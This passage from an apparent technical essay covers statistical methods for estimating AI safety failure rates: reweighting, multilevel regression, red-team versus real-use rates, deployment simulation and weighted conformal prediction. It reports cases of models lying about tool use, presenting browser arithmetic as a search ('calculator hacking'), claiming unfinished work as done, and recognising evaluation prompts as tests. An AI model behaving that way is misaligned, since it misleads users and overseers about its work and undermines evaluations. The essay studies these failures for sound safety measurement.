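Raking estimates how often features occur together by preserving their association in the calibration set, which may differ from the target's. Suppose half the target's requests are non-English and half are attack-like, and that language and type of request are unrelated in the calibration set. Raking then puts a quarter of the weight on each of the four combinations. If every attack-like request in the target is non-English, the correct weight on non-English attacks is one half. With failure rates of 80% for non-English attacks, 20% for English attacks and close to zero for everything else, raking gives an estimate of 25% when the true rate is 40%.

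*Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) applies raking to panels of language models playing survey respondents. The panels' makers had drawn each demographic attribute separately, and some shares were off by as much as 5.4 points. Raking corrected the shares but moved the study's summary score only from 17.56 to 17.71. According to the paper, raking could not make up for missing evidence about how the attributes go together. For example, a panel with the right numbers of pensioners and students can still contain far too many people who are both.

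### Multilevel regression with post-stratification

Multilevel regression with post-stratification keeps the fine groups and uses a statistical model to estimate the failure rate in each one. The model uses both the group's own cases and those of groups that share some of its features. The analyst then averages the estimates, weighting each group by its target share, as before.

As a simplified example of this borrowing, suppose attack-like requests fail half the time overall, and the variation between types implies that this overall rate should count as much as eight observed cases. A type with two calibration requests, both failures, gets an estimate of (2 + 4)/(2 + 8), or 60%, instead of 100%. A type with 200 requests would keep almost exactly its own rate, and a type with none would get 50%. A full model estimates how much weight to give the overall rate from the data and can use several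 features at once.

The classic demonstration is *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* (2015), in which Wei Wang, David Rothschild and colleagues used opinion polls they had run on the Xbox gaming platform before the 2012 US presidential election. About 93% of the respondents were men, compared with 47% of voters. The researchers divided the electorate into many thousands of groups by features such as sex, age, state and party, modelled voting intentions in each group, and weighted the groups by their shares in exit polls from the previous election. The adjusted results were close to those of leading poll analysts. It helped that they had hundreds of thousands of respondents and that party and past vote are unusually good predictors of how someone will vote. Few recorded features are as good at predicting whether a prompt will make a model misbehave.

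Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, used the same approach on 5.1 million web pages. They oversampled the most heavily linked sites, which hold 2.7% of eligible pages. Their model estimated the share of pages with AI-generated or AI-edited text for each combination of language, text length, site type and position in the web's network of links. Weighting each estimate by its group's page count gave an overall share of about 24% for August 2026, with 11.6% on the most central sites and 27.5% on the least central.

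The model also corrected for mistakes by the software that detects AI text, and allowed the error rates to differ between groups. This matters for safety estimates because reweighting magnifies labelling errors in the groups it weights most heavily. If an automated judge misses one of the five attack-like failures in the running example, the unweighted failure rate falls only from 2.3% to 2.2%, but the post-stratified estimate falls by six points, to 27.1%.

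An estimate that borrows information from other groups still needs evidence about the group itself. A new type of attack with no calibration cases gets an estimated rate based on the types the company has already seen, even if the new type always succeeds.

### Who supplies the target shares

Pollsters can take group shares from a census or an exit poll, but AI companies have no equivalent for the requests their models will receive. The nearest thing is a developer's own log, which is also incomplete. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, estimated misbehaviour rates from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They included only users who allow their data to be used to improve the models, and left out business accounts, programmers' direct access, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. They note that their estimates best represent this filtered set of conversations.

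Outsiders usually have to use a substitute. Williams and colleagues tested one by feeding new models the openings of old conversations and comparing the misbehaviour rates with those seen after release. The estimates were off by an average factor of 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations and 2.44 with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The outdated mix of requests made the estimates worse but not useless, although the old conversations probably also differed from new ones within each kind of request.

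Williams and colleagues sampled uniformly instead of post-stratifying. So did *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to hand over moral judgements and personal decisions to the assistant. Because the study gives rates by topic, readers can estimate the overall rate for a different mix of topics. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for such harm, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up roughly 40% of the total. If 30 percentage points of the traffic moved from software to relationships and the rates within topics stayed the same, the overall rate would rise by 2.1 to 2.4 percentage points.

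They may not stay the same. Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The riskier topics became more common over that period, but the rates within those topics rose too. An analyst who updated only the shares would have missed part of the increase. (People who rate conversations are themselves a selected group, and the study can't rule out that the kind of person giving ratings changed.)

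The error from using the wrong shares depends on how much the groups' failure rates differ. If the reviewers' requests are really 50% attack-like and 20% ordinary, the estimate should be 28.2%, not 33.1%. Confusing two groups that fail equally often would cause no error. Sampling error in the shares is usually a minor problem, because sorting requests takes less work than checking replies. Estimating the shares from just 100 of the reviewers' requests would raise the standard error only from 9.5 to 9.8 points.

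Inconsistent sorting is more dangerous because a larger sample doesn't reduce the error it causes. Suppose the reviewers call a request attack-like whenever it mentions weapons, while the company's staff use the label only for attempts to get around the safeguards. By the company's rule, the target might be 40% attack-like and 50% sensitive, which would make the correct estimate 25.1%. The company can avoid this error by applying one written rule, or one classifier, to both sets of requests.

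A pooled failure rate also depends on a set of group shares, even if nobody chose them. *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026), a study of how to label expressions of grievance in text, warns that a score pooled over an arbitrary mix of strata "estimates no well-defined quantity". A company unsure of the target mix can publish each group's failure rate and number of cases, along with the estimate under several plausible mixes. In the running example, fixing the share of ordinary requests at 10% and varying the share of attack-like requests from 40% to 70% gives estimates from 25.1% to 37.1%. The uncertainty from having only ten attack-like requests is wider, from about 14% to 52%, even if the shares are exactly right.

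## From red-team prompts to failure rates in real use

Many published safety figures raise the opposite problem. The labelled cases are prompts chosen because they make models fail, but readers want to know how often the model fails in ordinary use. Weighting each group's failure rate by its share of the target population works here too, but a different part of the estimate is uncertain.

### The running example in reverse

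The red team's 1,000 labelled prompts, which have the same proportions as the reviewers' requests, are now the source, and ordinary traffic is the target.

| Group | Red-team prompts | Failures | Share of ordinary use | Part of estimate (points) | Part of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 | 97% |
| Sensitive | 300 | 30 | 9% | 0.9 | 3% |
| Attack-like | 600 | 300 | 1% | 0.5 | under 0.1% |
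| All | 1,000 | 331 | 100% | 2.3 | 100% |

Reweighting lowers the estimated failure rate from the red team's 33.1% to 2.3%, with a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. The company could have got the same precision by labelling about 270 requests drawn at random from its log.

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 100 ordinary prompts, each of which counts as nine. The chance that none of them will fail is 37%, and the estimate would then drop to 1.4% with a misleadingly small standard error of less than 0.2 points. If one fails, an exact 95% interval for the ordinary failure rate runs from 0.03% to 5.4%, so the overall rate could be from about 1.4% to 6.3%. The 300 successful attacks probably took most of the red team's time, but they add only half a point to the estimate.

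The assumption that failure rates match within each group also matters most for ordinary requests. If the red team's attacks succeed 80% of the time and real users' attacks only 50%, the estimate is too high by 0.3 percentage points. But red teams seldom pick ordinary requests at random. If they pick awkward ones that fail 3% of the time instead of 1%, the estimate rises from 2.3% to 4.1%. Even requests that ask for the same thing are unlikely to fail at equal rates, since Angell and colleagues found that simply rewording a query could change its risk by orders of magnitude.

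The failure rate a red team measures also depends on how hard it tries. *CART* (2026) compares replaying stored prompts with an automated search that rewrites them in response to the model's answers. The search usually produced more failures, and the gap was largest where the stored prompts had almost never caused any. The same model can therefore have a measured failure rate near zero or well above it on the same underlying cases, depending on whether the prompts are replayed or rewritten.

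*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) predicts the number of incidents in deployment by multiplying each model's average failure rate, measured over 9,000 replies to 90 prompts, by the volume of traffic. That many replies give a precise rate for those 90 prompts, but the prediction is right only if users' requests fail as often. For the red team's prompts above, the same multiplication would predict 331,000 failures per million ordinary requests, when the true figure is 23,000.

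### Prompts that an earlier model failed

Developers often use hard prompts to compare models rather than to estimate a failure rate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports safety scores on conversations built around cases that existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on a fixed set of jailbreaks that attacker models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. It says the lower scores of two earlier models are therefore expected.

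The effect can be large. If the company tests a successor on the 23 requests its model failed in the original random sample, and the successor has the same failure rate in each group but fails on different requests, it will fail 9 × 1% + 9 × 10% + 5 × 50%, or about 3.5 of the 23, on average. The old model fails all 23 if its failures are repeatable. The successor therefore seems to have eliminated 85% of failures, although both models fail on 2.3% of ordinary requests.

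Two later models can be compared more fairly on the same prompts, because the prompts were not selected using either model's failures. The comparison still covers only requests that were difficult for an older model.

### What a clean benchmark implies about use

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Bandana Kaur shows that a benchmark result alone implies little about deployment. If a model passes n prompts drawn from a benchmark distribution P, the result puts an upper bound on its failure rate under P, but not under the distribution of real use, Q. All the failures could lie in a region that is very rare under P and very common under Q.

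For example, a model might fail on every prompt in a particular language. If one benchmark prompt in 10,000 is in that language, a test of 520 prompts has a 95% chance of finding no failures. But if a company's customers write in that language 80% of the time, the model would fail on at least 80% of their requests.

To get from the benchmark to deployment, an evaluator needs an assumption linking the two distributions. A limit on the importance weights would do. If no kind of request is more than B times as common in use as in the benchmark, and requests of the same kind fail equally often in both, then

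E_Q[L] = E_P[wL] ≤ B · E_P[L].

In the reversed example, B is 9. If all 1,000 red-team prompts had passed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.3% for prompts like the red team's and nine times that, 2.7%, for ordinary use. If a benchmark has no ordinary requests, overlap fails and no finite B exists.

Kaur also measured how much benchmark prompts differ from real queries. The benchmarks were AdvBench (520 prompts) and HarmBench (400 prompts), two public collections of harmful requests. The real queries were 9,089 opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Benchmark prompts had an average similarity to each other of 0.18 by wording and 0.19 by text embeddings, but their similarity to the real queries was only about 0.06 by either method. The two benchmarks also differed from each other about as much as from the real queries, so using both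 would not necessarily give a better picture of deployment.

These figures are a reason to doubt the linking assumption, but they don't show how wrong it would be. A narrow collection will usually have low similarity to a broad one, and prompts with similar wording can have very different failure rates. Kaur also cautions that LMSYS-Chat-1M mostly represents ordinary use. Real traffic also includes deliberate attacks, some encoded, written in other languages or disguised as role-play. A benchmark of attacks could differ greatly from ordinary queries and still resemble what attackers send, as its designers intend. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle this, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging existing benchmarks.

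The same gap affects predicted probabilities. In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) report a well-calibrated guardrail, but they tested it on prompts from the same three safety datasets as its training prompts.

### Why a hundred probes can be one trial

Bounds such as the rule of three require independent trials. A tester who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each one after reading the last reply, has run only one trial by Kaur's count. A second trial requires restarting with a different tester or random seed and carrying nothing over. If the campaign finds no failure, counting its prompts as a hundred trials gives an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate, but counting the campaign as one trial gives an upper bound of 95% on the chance that such a campaign finds a failure, which is almost no information.

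A red-team campaign that finds no failures can still be strong evidence that a model is not dangerous, if it would probably have exposed a dangerous one. In Kaur's example, a campaign succeeds 90% of the time if the model's risk is unacceptable and 10% of the time if it is acceptable. A campaign without a success is then nine times as likely for an acceptable model (0.9/0.1 = 9). If an unacceptable model failed once in 1,000 benchmark prompts and an acceptable one once in 2,000, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide the same evidence.

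A campaign that nearly always succeeds, whether or not the model is acceptable, is much less useful. If it breaks 90% of unacceptable models and 85% of acceptable ones, five clean campaigns in a row favour the hypothesis that the model is acceptable by a factor of only (0.15/0.10)⁵, or about 7.6, which is less than the factor from the single campaign in the first example. To learn a campaign's success rate against dangerous models, developers have to run it on a model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result.

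None of these calculations includes how often users behave like the red team. A successful campaign shows that the model can fail and how someone made it fail. It doesn't give a failure rate in real use, even if ten more testers repeat it.

Failure counts can also be unclear when the prompts are fixed. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. That gives a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that cause a failure. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt, the share of harmful responses could have been anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%. Users receive responses, so the share of harmful responses is more relevant to claims about deployment.

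### Replaying ordinary conversations

An obvious alternative is to stop choosing prompts for their difficulty. Williams and colleagues developed a method called deployment simulation, which tests a new model on a random sample of the conversations people had with its predecessor:

1. Pick user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
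2. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those in the real product.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Fix the instructions for grading each known kind of misbehaviour, and use its rate among the simulated replies as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading to the new model's real conversations and compare.

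The source is conversations with the old model, and the target is conversations with the new one. The method weights every conversation equally, so it assumes that people will use the new model much as they used the old one.

Williams and colleagues tested the method on OpenAI's GPT-5 series. The 1.3 million conversations mentioned earlier came from four releases. The researchers tracked 20 categories, including hateful content, encouragement of self-harm, invented facts and false claims about using tools. They fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, although they had revised the simulation after the model's release. Their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

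Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One assumed that each category's rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The other used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which come from real conversations that had led earlier models to misbehave and cover only nine categories of disallowed content. To predict rates in use from these prompts, they fitted a line for each category to the results of three earlier models. The line relates the logarithm of a model's failure rate on the prompts to the logarithm of its failure rate in use.

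This conversion is a form of linking assumption, and three points are very few to base it on. For help with non-violent wrongdoing, such as fraud, the failure rate on the hard prompts fell from 7.7% for GPT-5.2 to zero for GPT-5.4. The fitted line turned this into a forecast of 0.7 incidents per 100,000 replies, but the real rate fell only from about 13 to 11.

### How well the forecasts did

For a release decision, it may be enough to know whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Across three releases, there were 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the hard prompts did so in 7 (54%).

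Three of the hard prompts' six misses were ties. No model produced any extremist content on those prompts, so they couldn't indicate the direction of change, while the real rate went from 0.1 to 2.0, 0.8 and then 4.6 per 100,000. The difference is much smaller without the ties, at 9 out of 10 for the simulation and 7 out of 10 for the hard prompts, but repeatedly returning zero while the real rate changes is still a weakness of the hard prompts.

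The simulation estimated the size of the rates with lower error than the hard prompts did in 6 of the 9 categories for GPT-5.4. The average difference in error had a p-value of 0.047. Williams and colleagues don't treat this result as confirmatory because they corrected a mistake in the hard-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes.

The simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming nothing would change. It did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average error on the preregistered measure was slightly higher. Some of the GPT-5.4 results, given as rates per 100,000 replies, show why.

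| Behaviour | Previous model's rate | Simulation | Hard prompts | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | – | 206.8 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 11.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 63.4 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | – | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | – | 35.2 |

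The simulation correctly predicted that lies about tools would triple, which nobody could have learned from the previous rate. But it also predicted that calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search, would nearly disappear. Instead it tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21, while the previous rate was too low by a factor of 3. Williams and colleagues say that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

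They also point out that the simulation beat the previous rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison favors the simulation because it selects categories by their outcome, so the previous rate is off by at least a factor of 1.5 in every one of them. In the other nine categories, the simulation beat the previous rate only three times, and nobody knows before release which categories will change that much.

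The forecasts for all three releases had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale. Much of this correlation arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats the previous model's rates.

### Changed traffic or an unfaithful test

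A forecast can be wrong because people start using the new model differently, or because the test doesn't reproduce the conditions of the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations as well as on those of GPT-5.2. Let F be the forecast from GPT-5.2's conversations, S the simulated rate on GPT-5.4's own conversations, and R the real rate. Then

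F/R = (F/S) × (S/R).

The ratio F/S measures the effect of changed traffic, because it compares the same model in the same test environment on two sets of conversations. S/R measures how faithful the environment is, because it compares simulated and real replies to the same kind of traffic. The two errors can partly cancel. If changed traffic makes a forecast 50% too high and the environment halves it, the final forecast is only 25% too low.

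The environment caused most of the largest errors. Without its effect, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the environment must therefore account for at least an eightfold error. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference, which they have since fixed, between the software that generated their test replies and the software behind ChatGPT.

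This is good news for the method, since developers can repair a test environment more easily than they can predict how people will behave. But the evidence that changed traffic has a small effect comes from one pair of similar models released a few months apart. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence of robustness when a new model gives users major new abilities. For example, if a new model can make purchases for the first time, users will send it requests that no sample of old conversations contains.

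OpenAI now uses the method routinely. In the GPT-5.6 card, it forecast about 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 replies and a rise in disallowed sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07%. When OpenAI simulated the older GPT-5.5 on that model's own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2. This test measures only error from the simulated environment, not error from changes in traffic. OpenAI also couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much. The improvement in the environment is encouraging, but the card includes no new test of a complete forecast.

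Reproducing the environment is hardest for agents, whose next step can depend on files, websites and the results of hundreds of earlier commands. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would risk causing the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools' responses, giving it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. If the imitation were perfect, a model asked to pick the real continuation would choose the simulated one 50% of the time. It did so 49.5% of the time when the simulator had these resources, and 11.6% when it did not.

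OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on simulations of more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra received about 53% fewer flags than GPT-5.6 Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI treats this result mainly as evidence about internal use, because outside customers use the model differently.

### Prompts that look like tests

Another advantage of replaying real conversations, rather than writing prompts for a test, is that the model is less likely to recognise the test. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether its own transcripts came from real use or an evaluation. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.1% of those from replayed conversations and 5.4% of those from real use.

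If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, two requests on the same topic can have different failure rates depending on how artificial they look. Reweighting by topic would not correct this error. The red team's failure rate could therefore be too low, even though the team chose its prompts to cause failures. The detection rates don't measure how much recognising a test changes behaviour, but they do suggest caution in treating test prompts and real requests in the same group as interchangeable.

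### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't sample a company's private logs. But Williams and colleagues found that forecasts based on WildChat, the older public collection, were right about which of two models was better in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had five OpenAI models answer about 100,000 WildChat conversations and used the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour to forecast rates in real use. Average errors were within a factor of about three, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11. The WildChat responses also included calculator hacking by GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, although the original conversations long predated that model.

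The forecasts were much worse for six behaviours involving tool use and longer tasks, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done. On one measure, their errors were about 37 times as large as those for the other behaviours. That is hard to reconcile with an overall average of about three, so the two figures presumably use different kinds of average. It makes sense that the errors were larger for these behaviours, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. Long tasks are too rare in such data for an analyst to learn much about them, however many conversations the analyst replays.

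Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. For 11 models, they compared this ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that creates artificial conversations to draw out serious misbehaviour. The two rankings agreed on 53 of the 55 pairs of models. So deliberately selected cases can sometimes rank models correctly even when their failure rates don't indicate how often models fail in real use. The OpenAI hard prompts did worse at this, but they were used to detect changes in particular categories between successive models from one company. Differences in overall quality between models from several companies and generations are probably easier to detect. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that the rankings may also agree because Petri's overall score partly reflects common failures such as invented facts, in which case the agreement is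 weaker evidence about rare, serious ones.

### What each design can answer

Uniform sampling is the right way to estimate how often something happens in ordinary use. Its main limitation is that it can miss rare behaviours. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

An audit for unknown kinds of failure needs even more data, because one odd reply may not be enough to reveal a pattern. Williams and colleagues found no new kind of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations. They calculated that this rules out, with 95% confidence, any new kind that occurs in more than about one in 35,000 conversations. The calculation assumes that at most ten new kinds exist and that the audit never misses one with ten or more examples. The only new misbehaviour they know of in the series was calculator hacking, and they say the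 audit would have found it before release. But calculator hacking was relatively common in GPT-5.1, so the audit's ability to find it is limited evidence that it would catch subtler problems.

Red-teaming is better suited to finding rare but severe failures. A tester can find a failure in an afternoon that random sampling would miss in a million conversations, and the company can then fix it. OpenAI therefore describes deployment simulation as a complement to red-teaming, not a replacement. A company that uses both methods should report their results separately. Averaging 331 failures in 1,000 red-team prompts with 23 in 1,000 random requests would give 17.7%, which is the failure rate for an even mix of the two that doesn't occur in real use.

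### What labelled attack traffic would add

Neither design measures how often attacks succeed in real use. Random sampling finds too few attacks to estimate the rate, and the 600 attack-like prompts came from the red team rather than from users.

A collection of real attacks with checked outcomes would fill this gap. Even without the outcomes, an analyst could see which types of attack are common and reweight the red team's prompts to match. With the outcomes, the analyst could also test whether attacks of the same type succeed equally often in both sets. Checking 100 real attack-like requests would give their success rate with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. If only 20 succeeded, compared with half of the red team's, the company would know that its red team's prompts were not representative.

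Data on how often attacks succeed would change the estimate of the overall failure rate very little. Attack-like requests are 1% of ordinary use, so the overall rate is 1.8% if none of them succeed and 2.8% if all of them do. The data would matter for a claim about attacks, or for an estimate that counts a successful attack as far more harmful than a bad recipe.

Collecting such data would also involve selection. If the company includes only requests that its filters recognise as attacks, it will miss those disguised as ordinary requests, which may be the most successful. To find them, it would also have to check a random sample of the requests its filters let through. The source of the logs matters too, since attackers may prefer the temporary chats and direct access that Williams and colleagues left out. Even a complete record would describe only attacks on past safeguards, and attackers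 can change their methods once they learn where a new threshold lies.

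## Weighted conformal prediction

Importance weighting and post-stratification estimate how often a model fails across a whole target distribution, but an operator who screens replies one at a time needs a limit on the harm grade of each reply. In the opening section's example, split conformal prediction added a margin to a monitor's predicted harm grades so that the resulting limits covered the raters' grades for 95% of replies. The margin was based on ordinary traffic, where attack-like requests are rare. If most new requests are attack-like and the monitor underrates the harm in replies to them, the margin will be too small.

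Tibshirani and colleagues showed how to choose the margin when new requests follow the target distribution Q and the analyst knows the importance weights. Their method changes only the way the threshold is calculated:

1. Compute the nonconformity score Sᵢ of each calibration case, as in split conformal prediction.
2. Give each calibration case its importance weight w(Xᵢ), and give the new request its own weight w(x).
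3. Divide every weight by the total, w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x), so that the n+1 shares add up to 1.
4. Place each calibration case's share at its score. Place the new request's share at infinity, because nobody knows its score yet.
5. Take as the threshold the smallest value that has a total share of at least 1−α at or below it. The prediction set contains every grade whose score is no higher than the threshold.

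If all the weights are equal, each case has a share of 1/(n+1) and the threshold is the same as in ordinary conformal prediction. The analyst needs to know the weights only up to a constant factor, as with self-normalised estimates.

Unlike the ordinary threshold, the weighted one depends on the new request. The more over-represented a request is in the target, the larger the share at infinity. *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) states that the threshold is infinite exactly when the calibration cases' shares add up to less than 1−α, which means the new request's share exceeds α.

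### Why the weights restore coverage

Suppose the raters have graded the new reply too, but someone has shuffled all n+1 cases and removed the label marking the new one. If the cases are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be the new one, but under covariate shift some are more likely than others.

Suppose we have two requests from the running example, one ordinary and one attack-like, and one came from the company's log and the other from the reviewers. The log produces an ordinary request and the reviewers an attack-like one with probability 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54, and the reverse happens with probability 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001. The attack-like request is therefore 540 times as likely as the ordinary one to have come from the reviewers. The importance weights of the two requests, 60 and 0.111, have the same ratio.

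With n+1 cases, write zᵢ for the input and outcome of case i. The likelihood that case i is the new one is

Q(zᵢ) × (product of P(zⱼ) over the other cases) = w(xᵢ) × (product of P(zⱼ) over all cases).

The ratio Q(zᵢ)/P(zᵢ) equals w(xᵢ) because, under covariate shift, the probability of an outcome given the input is the same in both distributions. The product on the right is the same for every i, so the probability that case i is the new one is w(xᵢ) divided by the sum of all the weights, which is the share the algorithm gives it.

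Given the collection of n+1 cases, but not which one is new, the new score is therefore a random draw from the n+1 scores, with the shares as probabilities. A draw from any distribution is at or below that distribution's 1−α quantile with probability at least 1−α. This holds for every collection of cases, so it also holds on average.

The operator doesn't know the new score, so they calculate the threshold with infinity in its place. This doesn't affect whether the set covers the true grade. Raising a score that is already above the quantile doesn't change the quantile, so the new score exceeds the threshold calculated with infinity exactly when it exceeds the one calculated with its true value.

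Tibshirani and colleagues call the property behind this proof weighted exchangeability. Cases are weighted exchangeable if their joint density can be written as

w₁(z₁) × … × wₙ₊₁(zₙ₊₁) × g(z₁, …, zₙ₊₁),

where g has the same value whatever the order of the cases. Ordinary exchangeability is the special case in which every wᵢ is constant. Under covariate shift only the last one varies. The definition doesn't require the cases to be independent, although in the more general setting the shares can be very hard to compute.

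### An infinite threshold in the running example

The 1,000 calibration requests have a total weight of 1,000. A new attack-like request adds a weight of 60, which is placed at infinity and makes up 60/1,060, or 5.7%, of the new total. Because 5.7% is more than 5%, the threshold at α = 0.05 is infinite. The prediction set then contains every grade from 0 to 100, so the coverage guarantee holds but the operator learns nothing about the request's grade. At α = 0.10 the threshold is finite.

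The alternative is to calibrate each group separately, but with only ten attack-like cases, this can't support an α below 9.1%, as calculated earlier. The table below compares the two methods, assuming the attack-like requests have the ten highest scores in the calibration set.

| α | Weighted threshold, attack-like | Weighted threshold, ordinary and sensitive | Separate threshold, attack-like |
|---|---|---|---|
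| 5% | Infinite | Highest attack-like score | Infinite |
| 6% | Highest attack-like score | Highest attack-like score | Infinite |
| 10% | Highest attack-like score | Second-highest attack-like score | Highest attack-like score |

At a permitted miss rate of 6%, weighting seems to produce more informative prediction sets from the same ten attack-like cases because its guarantee is weaker. It limits the average miss rate over the reviewers' requests, not the rate for attack-like requests alone. Separate calibration returns every possible grade for attack-like requests, so it never misses. With the weighted threshold, a new attack-like request has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring above all ten in the calibration set, so its prediction set misses the true grade 9.1% of the time. If ordinary and sensitive requests never score that high, the miss rate over the reviewers' requests is 0.60 × 9.1%, or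 5.5%, which satisfies the weighted guarantee. Unnecessarily wide sets for the other requests offset the extra misses on attack-like ones.

So the weighted guarantee holds on average over one particular target. If the reviewers start sending only attack-like requests, the miss rate rises to 9.1% and the old guarantee no longer applies. Separate thresholds limit the miss rate within each group, and so for any mix of the groups, without the company needing to know the target shares.

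At 10%, separate thresholds are better here. The threshold for attack-like requests is the same, while the threshold for ordinary requests is the 811th of their own 900 scores instead of one set by attacks. A company with a few recorded groups and enough cases in each has little reason to use weighted conformal prediction. Weighting is more useful when the inputs vary continuously or have too many features to divide the cases into groups of reasonable size.

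Weighting also takes less data to produce a finite threshold. True weights average 1 over the source, so the calibration weights sum to about n, and the threshold is finite if n is at least w(x)(1−α)/α. For an attack-like request with a weight of 60, at α = 0.05, that is 60 × 19, or 1,140 random requests. A separate threshold needs 19 attack-like requests, which would take about 1,900 random requests to collect.

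### The aerofoil experiment

Tibshirani and colleagues tested their method on 1,503 NASA measurements of the noise made by aerofoils (wing sections). Each record has five features, including the frequency of the sound and the angle of the aerofoil. They split the records at random 5,000 times, each time fitting a linear regression to a quarter of the records, calibrating on another quarter and testing on the remaining half.

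To create a shift, the researchers resampled the test records with probabilities proportional to exp(x₅ − x₁), where x₁ is the logarithm of the frequency and x₅ is a measure of airflow near the surface. The shifted test set therefore contained more low-frequency records with high x₅. Because the researchers chose this formula, they knew the true weights and knew that the relationship between features and noise had not changed. The intervals were meant to cover the true noise level 90% of the time.

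| Test records | Method | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Not shifted | Ordinary | 90.2% |
| Shifted | Ordinary | 82.2% |
| Shifted | Weighted, true weights | 90.8% |
| Shifted | Weighted, estimated weights | 91.0% |

The ordinary intervals were as long on the shifted records as on the others, so their length did not reveal that coverage had fallen by eight points.

Weighting restored average coverage, but coverage varied more from one split to the next than it did without a shift. A few heavily weighted records determine the threshold, so it can change substantially depending on whether their scores happen to be high or low. In the running example, with an effective sample size of about 27, the coverage of a nominal 90% threshold would typically vary by about 5 percentage points between calibration sets, compared with about 1 point for 1,000 equally weighted cases. A company has only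 one calibration set, so this variation matters more to it than the average over 5,000 splits.

Logistic regression and a random forest both produced weights that gave 91.0% coverage. But the random forest's weights sometimes led to much longer intervals, and they made coverage slightly more variable even when there was no shift to correct. The formula that generated the shift had exactly the form that logistic regression assumes, which gave logistic regression an advantage it would rarely have in real applications.

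Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift*, used the same data and artificial shift to test a version that outputs a probability distribution instead of a set. An operator could use this distribution to find, for example, the chance that raters will grade a reply above 50. Their simulations suggest that the distributions are calibrated under covariate shift, but they conjecture this rather than prove it.

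### What estimated weights do to the guarantee

The proof needs the true weights. If an analyst uses estimated weights ŵ instead, the method is exactly valid for a different target, the one that ŵ describes. How much coverage this can cost on the real target depends on how far apart the two targets are. Lei and Candès (2020), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, prove that, with ŵ scaled to average 1 over the source,

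coverage ≥ 1 − α − ½ E_P|ŵ(X) − w(X)|.

The last term is the largest possible difference between the probabilities that the two targets give to any event.

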